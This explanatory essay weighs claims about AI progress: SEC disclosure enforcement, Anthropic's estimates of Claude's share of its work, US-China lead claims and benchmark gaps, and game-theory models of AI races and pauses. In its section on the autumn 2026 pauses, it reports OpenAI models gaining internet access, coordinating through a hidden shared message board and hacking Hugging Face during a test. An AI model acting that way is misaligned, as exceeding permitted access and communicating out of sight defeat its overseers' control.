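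The SEC is examining what AI companies tell investors, amid fears of an AI bubble, according to *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 30 October 2026). David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said that where companies fail to make accurate disclosures, "enforcement will be present". He named no company under examination.

The SEC has no special rule for claims about AI. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), SEC staff said in June 2024 that they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and report any effects on their business that are important to investors. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC chair outlines AI vision in first dedicated address* (2026)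 reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and two other commissioners were sceptical and thought the existing rules were enough.

The agency is also bringing fewer cases overall. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, down from 456 the year before and 583 the year before that. Woodcock does not regard the number of cases as a measure of success, and his priorities include fraud and financial reporting. Still, the totals give a company deciding whether to exaggerate little reason to think it is more likely to be caught than before.

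### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic has published two estimates of how much of the company's work is done by Claude, its AI model. In an October 2026 securities filing, shortly before it first sold shares to the public, it said that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. According to Infobae, a news site, it also said that each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. A month earlier, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic had estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

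The filing deserves more trust as a statement of fact because a company selling shares to the public is liable for important false statements in its registration documents, even those made in good faith. Anthropic can also count code from its own records, which investigators could demand to see.

The 90 per cent figure may be cautious. If output per engineer has risen from 1 unit to 45 and Claude writes exactly 90 per cent, engineers still write 4.5 units each by hand, far more than in 2024. If they write no more than they did then, Claude's share must be about 98 per cent. "Over 90 per cent" covers both possibilities, and a company liable for overstatements has good reason to choose the lower number.

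The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Claude may write long programs where an engineer would have written short ones, or write code for experiments that produce nothing useful. METR, the outside evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, not 45 times as fast.

The estimate of 26 per cent is closer to what rivals and regulators want to know, but it is harder to check because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the models wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 18 per cent. The February figure is somewhat reassuring, because the same error rate would have produced a reading of at least 10 per cent that month. But the ratings could have become less reliable since then if Anthropic changed the rating model, or if people and Claude now share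 tasks so closely that it is hard to say who led. Outsiders could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

Anthropic probably had conflicting incentives when it published the estimate. Investors may like the idea of an AI that can lead research, but regulators may find it alarming, and rivals may hurry to match it. These risks make the estimate somewhat more believable than a boast with no drawbacks.

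### Musk's admission

On 10 November 2026 Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8, a model his company had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He also predicted that the next version, Grok 5, would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, International Business Times UK reported. Grok's developer, xAI, is part of Musk's company SpaceX.

The admission is easy to believe because it could drive away xAI's customers and recruits. People rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them, which is why American courts accept some second-hand evidence of statements against the speaker's interest. But the admission may not have hurt Musk much. Once Grok 4.8 came out, anyone could compare it with Opus 5.5, so a false boast would have fooled people only until then. He also gave customers a reason to wait for Grok 5, as firms do when they announce a product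 early.

The prediction deserves much less trust. It could help xAI keep customers, staff and investors, and nobody could test it for weeks. The admission that Grok 4.8 was behind may have made the prediction sound more candid, but it is little help in judging how good Grok 5 will be. Musk risks some embarrassment if he misses the deadline, but he would risk far more under a contract with penalties for late delivery. Even if he is right, Grok 5 will have overtaken a model that Anthropic released in September, and Anthropic may have a better one by then.

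## Government claims to lead in AI

A president's claim that his country leads the world in AI is harder to test than Musk's admission about Grok 4.8, because a country can be ahead in some respects and behind in others.

### What a country can lead in

A government that claims to lead in AI most often means that its country's companies have the best model. Among models the public could use, the United States led by this measure in early December 2026. Raschka (2026) compared models on a common scale in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 368 points. The best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337.

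The American advantage in computing power is much larger. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. But factories in Taiwan make most of the best American-designed chips. China also added over 400 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added roughly 50.

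Whether China or the United States leads in adopting AI depends on the measure. China installs more than half of the world's new factory robots, and Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads during 2025, but American companies earn far more from selling access to AI. Military use is the hardest to judge because armed forces hide much of it. An army that has trained with a slightly worse model may also get more out of it than an army that has just received a better one.

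Officials and analysts often describe a lead in months, meaning how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The number depends heavily on which tests they use, so it is less precise than it sounds.

### What American and Chinese officials have said

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China, according to *Donald Trump dénonce les tentatives de contrôle de l'IA*. He was arguing against international control of AI, which he called a globalist plot. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he promised to encourage the technology and said American documents would use a new name for it. A week later he signed an executive order adopting the new name, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

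Trump repeated his claim that the United States was ahead of China in AI in November, the week he visited Shenzhen. He added that whoever won the race would win everything, according to الوطن's *ترامب* (2026), an Egyptian newspaper report. On 4 December he made the claim again and called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world, according to Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

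Other American officials have put more weight on the danger of losing. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects several examples. Vice President Vance warned in May 2025 that if America paused, it might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The same month, Senator Ted Cruz used the race to argue against European-style regulation. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered faster military adoption on the grounds that "speed wins".

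Chinese leaders talk more about catching up. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, to face up to China's gaps in basic theory and core technologies, and called for self-reliance. In his New Year address that December, he praised the country's AI models and its progress on chips. Much of the difference in tone is probably because he was urging officials to work harder in the first speech and celebrating with the public in the second.

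In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang told a foreign audience at a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He mentioned the shortage of chips and proposed a new body for international cooperation. A government seeking the support of poorer countries benefits from appearing excluded.

### Why officials overstate a lead or a threat

Claiming to lead in AI brings a government prestige at home and may attract allies. Other governments would rather build on the chips and models of the likely winner, so claiming the lead can help a country gain it, much as announcing a product early can win customers away from an established network. The claim might also discourage a rival from spending, although the Cold War cases give little reason to expect this between two large powers.

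Officials exaggerate a threat when they want money or a change of policy. Suppose a spending programme would speed a country up by six months. It would change who leads only if the country would otherwise be less than six months behind, not if it were two years behind or already ahead. An official asking for the money therefore does best to describe the race as close, whatever the truth, so the public learns very little from a claim such as "We are ahead, but only just."

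Supporters of export controls can say that the controls are working if Chinese models are far behind, and that they need tightening if the models are close. Opponents can say that a small gap proves the controls have failed. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, and partly blamed Western regulation. Nvidia was then lobbying to sell more of its chips to China. Arbel and Tokson also quote the head of a technology trade group, who called a ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China".

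Chinese officials have a reason to be modest that American officials lack, because boasting could bring tighter controls on the chips that Chinese companies still want to buy. Politicians in either country risk much less by exaggerating than companies do, because investors can sue a company that misstates its progress. Voters may eventually learn that a politician's claim was exaggerated, as they did with the missile gap, but usually only after the election and the budget vote.

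### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the approach with o1 four months earlier and kept its methods secret. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's release still revealed the most important fact, that the approach worked. They say competitors then redirected their efforts towards it.

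DeepSeek released R1's weights, so outsiders could test the model on their own computers within days. It was plainly strong, but they still disagree about how close it came to closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1's release. By Raschka's figures, R1 was 130 days behind at launch, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the year before. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* judged that R1 had not really caught up with closed reasoning models on the tasks it examined.

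Nobody could test the cost in the same way. The famous figure of about $5.6 million came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek said V3's final training run had taken 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and it assumed that each chip rented for $2 an hour. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated in the report. In September 2025 DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000.

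Outsiders could at least check whether the figure was plausible. Training takes roughly six calculations for each token and each parameter in use. (A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights.) V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage, which implies about 340 trillion calculations per second on each chip. An H800 can do nearly 1,000 trillion at the usual precision, so the claim requires only ordinary efficiency. But the weights don't show how many tokens DeepSeek used or how many runs failed. An auditor would need the company's logs to confirm those numbers.

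The greater exaggeration came from people who compared $5.6 million with the whole budgets of American companies. Industry analysts estimated that DeepSeek had spent over $500 million on hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the normal downward trend. Amodei was a competitor and supported export controls, so he had reason to play down the achievement, but his comparison was fairer. A follower can also save money by learning from the leader. Arbel and Tokson note that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, which suggests that its training data included ChatGPT's answers.

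The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January. The next day Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The comparison with Sputnik was loose, since the Soviet Union had reached orbit first and DeepSeek was second with a reasoning model. Americans were alarmed by how little time and money DeepSeek seemed to have needed.

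The White House still made the comparison in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", promised victory "just like we won the space race". The plan called for fewer rules, more open American models and stricter enforcement of chip controls. R1 probably did more to win support for this programme than to inspire it. Trump had cancelled President Biden's AI safety order on the day R1 came out, and he ordered officials to remove barriers to AI development three days later, before the markets had reacted to R1.

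### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

A product launch can send a political message without an official statement. On 29 August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei put its Mate 60 Pro phone on sale with no launch event. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China at the time, and her department ran the export controls meant to keep advanced chips from Huawei. Huawei said almost nothing about the phone's processor. TechInsights took the phone apart for Bloomberg and found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process. That process was about five years behind the best in the world but better than many in Washington had expected.

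Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that American pressure had failed, and people online joked that Raimondo was Huawei's new brand ambassador. She told Congress that the timing upset her. There is no public evidence that Huawei chose the date because of her visit. Huawei also had a commercial reason to hurry, because Apple was about to launch a new iPhone.

Taking the phone apart showed what the chip was, but not what it cost or how many SMIC could make. In September 2023, Raimondo said she had seen no evidence of production at scale. In April 2024, she cited the same chip as a sign that the controls were working, saying it was years behind American chips. The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, but officials had begun preparing the new rules before the phone appeared.

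### How governments test foreign models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American government's main tester of Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's method assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Each model gets a single score, and every extra 200 points triples its odds of solving a given task.

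V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 had a 50 per cent chance of completing, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. V4 performed much like GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. Public mathematics contests hardly separated the models, which all scored at least 90 per cent. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 60 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look bad. But it chose to weight all five fields equally, and a different weighting would have changed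 the estimated gap. Outsiders also can't rerun private tests such as PortBench.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together in July, but only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack that the British institute had earlier used on Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never managed to use one to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on about 20.

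The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The public gets these models with safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The American advantage would therefore be smaller for an ordinary criminal than in these tests.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, responded that the United States "continues to lead in frontier AI". That was probably true, but he drew a general conclusion from a preliminary test of one skill, run partly by his own department. Moonshot's choice of evidence was no more neutral. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

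### Three months behind, or seven

Most estimates compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. They also estimate the gap between China and the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

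| Estimate | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 93 days |

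One reason for the spread is that private benchmarks show larger gaps than public ones. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The models may have seen some of the public questions in training, as o3 may have before it was scored on FrontierMath.

Cybersecurity may also be a special case. Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a low cybersecurity score wouldn't show that the company couldn't do better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, or training one model on another's answers, as another possible reason for low scores. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.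 If American models refuse to write attacks, models trained on their answers have fewer examples to learn from.

The measured gap also depends on the date chosen. Raschka counts the days since a closed model first matched the open model's score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither model had changed. Customers had been able to use it online since its launch on 23 October, when it was 52 days behind. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5, then 31 days old, scored higher that day on a different index from the same benchmarking firm.

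The number of months between two models is also a poor guide to how much they differ in ability, because progress is uneven. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days and 31 points behind the leader. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was almost as many days behind Kimi (84) but only 14 points behind it.

None of these estimates covers unreleased models. If American companies use their best models internally for four months before release and Chinese companies for one, a public gap of three months means a private gap of 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months. If the two delays were swapped, the private gap would be zero. OpenAI's recent proofs came from a model it has not released, so the American delay is above zero, but its usual length is unknown. Outsiders know even less about China, where a state laboratory could have a strong model that has never appeared on any index.

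### Whether it is a race at all

Arbel and Tokson think comparing AI competition to the space race is misleading. The space race had a clear end point, the Moon landing, they argue, but competition in AI has none, and whoever is ahead this year has won nothing permanent. Knowledge also spreads so fast that a leader's progress may speed up its rivals, as o1 did. Talk of a race may also create one, because each country treats the other's spending as evidence of hostile intent. They still want the United States to lead, but they want it to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as it does for medicines or cars.

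Supporters of the race framing can reply that a temporary lead can still matter. A few months' head start in finding software flaws could help defenders, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview. Some leads have also lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, though they attribute those leads to manufacturing skill that is much harder to copy than software. Supporters can also reply that one country cannot end a race by calling it something else while its rival keeps competing.

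The strongest disagreement is about AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and its progress doubles in speed once its models reach a certain level. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader has made further progress that would have taken six months at the old pace. If the follower then speeds up just as much, it stays three months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this effect. If they are wrong, a lead that looks constant in months could become much more valuable.

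The record so far supports Arbel and Tokson on how fast models spread. The lags at launch that Raschka reports range from about two to six months, with no sign that either side is gaining a lasting lead. But the United States has about seven times China's share of computing power, and chips are much harder to copy than ideas. Arbel and Tokson agree that a lasting lead would have to come from chips, data centres and power stations. Rivals can see most of those by satellite, so governments have less room to bluff about them than about their models.

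## Does disclosure make a dangerous race safer?

A competitor deciding whether to reveal its progress usually thinks about its own chances of winning. If the technology could cause a disaster, the decision matters to everyone else too, because rivals who learn of its progress may become more or less careful.

### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this problem, in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety of 0.6 scores 0.9, and if it wins, there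 is a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead, because the follower then can't overtake it even by abandoning all precautions. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can choose full safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent.

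If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. The stronger team still wins, and the chance of disaster falls to 33 per cent. If neither team knows its own capability, both choose full safety, because cutting corners would add too little to their chance of winning.

Secrecy makes the race safer because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. Close races are the dangerous ones when teams know each other's capabilities, but if each team knows only its own, the danger comes from races in which even the winner is weak. If µ rises to 10, so that skill matters much more than risk-taking, the chance of disaster is about 10 per cent with shared information and 1.3 per cent without it.

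The result depends on how much the teams dislike losing. If a rival's success is only half as bad as a disaster and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent when capabilities are public and 56 per cent when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

### When small leads decide the race

The team with the higher score always wins in that model, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The chance that a competitor wins is

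1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in scores and m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50.

Revealing capabilities now has two opposed effects. If competitors discover they are far apart, they compete less, since the follower is unlikely to catch up. If they discover they are close, they cut corners, since a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. In the main numerical example, disclosure makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The difference can be small. With the same numbers, if luck plays no part, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent with or without disclosure.

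Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with historical cases. They suggest that credible information from the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up during the supposed missile gap, but the Soviet Union would have had to prove its own weakness. Their example of a public race between close rivals is the one that followed Sputnik. For secrecy between close rivals, they use South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons without prompting others to do the same. This case is weaker evidence because it isn't clear who would have raced against South Africa.

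They expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures, which suggests that competitors should be open early and secretive later. This advice is hard to follow, because nobody can measure m and rivals don't forget what they have learned. For now, leading AI developers often overtake each other, so by this reasoning disclosure probably does more good than harm. That could change if AI sped up its own development so much that a small lead became permanent.

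Exaggeration can also make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may persuade governments that cutting corners is worthwhile. Rivals may also copy each other's recklessness, as players in the online AI-race experiment seemed to do.

### Rivals who would both rather stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and examines why such a pause is hard to coordinate.

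In their model, each of two firms keeps advancing until it chooses to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Pushing the technology further might cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but using what they have already built is safe. Once the danger is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does too. If each can see at once when the other stops, both will have stopped by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to go on.

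This reasoning is weaker when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the rival's work might cause a disaster in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens.

In one of the paper's examples, if the rates are taken as yearly, continued racing brings a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. Each firm gets the equivalent of ten years' current profits if both stop, but only about 1.2 years' worth if both race forever. Stopping first is better than racing as long as the rival would notice the stop within 15 years on average, a delay firms can tolerate only because racing is so dangerous.

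### Why faster detection can first hurt and then help

The rival might never stop, which is a harder problem. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is either willing to stop if the other does, or "crazy", meaning it will race whatever happens. The table gives a firm's payoff, in years of current profit, when its rival is willing to stop.

| What the firm does | Rival's stop takes 4 years to detect | 2 years | 6 months |
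|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the same time as its rival | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps racing until it sees that its rival has stopped | 4.1 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Stops first and waits for its rival to notice | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Races forever, as does its rival | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the rival is crazy, a firm gets 0.7 by stopping and 1.2 by racing.

With a two-year delay, the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other:

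- If each thinks there is less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, both always race.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. Neither will stop first.
- Above 17 per cent, a firm that expects its rival to hold out gains by stopping first. Two willing firms may still both race forever, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows. At 50 per cent, the chance is at most about 4 per cent.

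Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner, but it also makes waiting for the other firm to stop more attractive, because proof will come sooner. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If detection takes four years, they can agree to stop together. If it takes two years, each would rather wait to see whether the other stops, so the agreement fails and both race. If it takes six months, stopping first is worth the risk.

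Even then, the improvement is modest, because quick detection can't make up for a near-total lack of trust. At 8.3 per cent trust and a six-month delay, the chance that two willing firms both race forever could still be as high as 89 per cent. At 50 per cent trust, it would be below 1 per cent.

These percentages apply only to an extremely dangerous technology. The conclusions also change if what the firms have already built remains dangerous after they stop. The firms then have less to gain from stopping, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a severe danger can't end the race once it has stopped rising.

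### The gap between internal and public models

AI companies can also slow down for a while and speed up again. A second model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In this model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI is ahead of it. Companies can race at full speed or slow down to match safety research.

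They then assume that a firm's internal model becomes public only after a delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. If working safely means going at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm will be ahead by three months of full-speed work when its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but it won't catch up if both go at full speed.

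Firms can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. In an example with invented numbers, safety again advances at half of full speed. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them at 25 per cent a year, and both firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year. If getting ahead of safety carries a disaster rate of 15 per cent a year, the firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 14 months. At 13 per cent, the limit is less than three months. Below 12.5 per cent, they cannot sustain pacing with any delay, however short, because cheating pays even if the rival sees it almost immediately. At 25 per cent or more, they can sustain pacing however long the delay.

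Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through embedded evaluators such as METR. Transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. In the version with a delay, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race, however short the delay.

### Promising not to abuse a lead

Disclosure may also frighten a rival that fears an accident less than what the leader will do after winning. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if the United States were about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. Those countries might attack first, so the American government could try to show that it would not use its advantage against them.

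Patell and Guest examine the four kinds of costly signal that Quek identified:

- **Sunk costs** sort governments the wrong way. Suppose an attack would cost the United States 20, and an aggressive American government would gain another 100 by dominating its rivals later. If an upfront payment of 15 would prevent the attack, both a restrained government and an aggressive one would pay. At 25, only the aggressive one would.
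- **Instalment costs**, such as a continuing programme of safety research, have the same weakness because the government pays them however it behaves.
- **Tying hands**, for example with a public promise, works only if breaking the promise would cost more than 100. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer have the power to.
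- **Reducible costs** are more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them.

A deposit of chips large enough to deter an aggressive government may be politically impossible, and a government with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force. Powerful AI could also make the country so rich that losing the chips wouldn't deter it. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change, so rivals that trust today's leaders may still fear what those leaders or their successors would do with so much power.

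A stronger alternative is to make abuse impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to help with it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to know that no secret unrestricted model existed, and that the restricted model wouldn't help to build one.

Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent war. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such dominance is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then abuse it. The overall chance is 15 per cent. If the rival would attack only above 10 per cent, persuading it that the chance of abuse is 30 per cent would prevent war, because the overall chance would fall to 7.5 per cent. But the attempt could backfire if, for example, new rules for weapons designed by AI led the rival to think that the United States expected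 to have such weapons soon, which would raise its first two estimates.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people at AI companies wanted to be able to slow down together. More than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a statement about pacing AI development. OpenAI replied that the world might at some point need to slow the rate of progress (quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic then paused or delayed some of their own work.

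OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its rivals would have seen little sign of the pause, which did not cover launches of finished models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol during those 11 days. Outsiders had to trust OpenAI about what had stopped and for how long. It did not announce its embedded assessors until November.

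A company may not know enough about its own training to describe it accurately. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they could use what was in effect a shared message board. It found out only after its models hacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI has since tightened its controls, and says it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Rivals would take much longer to learn of the halt.

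Anthropic's measures were easier to respond to because Amodei announced them while they were in progress. On 30 November he said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

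Rivals can easily check the pause in releases, but not the other two measures. Satellite pictures can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are pretraining a large model or running the smaller experiments that Anthropic says will continue. Rivals still have some reason to believe Amodei, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, and lying about its training plans could bring lawsuits from investors.

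Pausing releases, the most visible measure, may make pacing harder to sustain. If Anthropic develops new models but doesn't release them, the gap between its internal and public capabilities grows, and rivals have more reason to suspect a hidden lead. The pause may still be worthwhile as protection against misuse, but it makes reports from inside the company more important.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of six weeks. The group itself favours a much longer delay and wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But a small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies can keep training.

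The delay could matter more if it persuaded rivals to slow down too. They would first need to believe it was real. If METR, which has researchers inside Anthropic, confirmed in January that no large pretraining run had started early, rivals would have much better evidence than Amodei's word.
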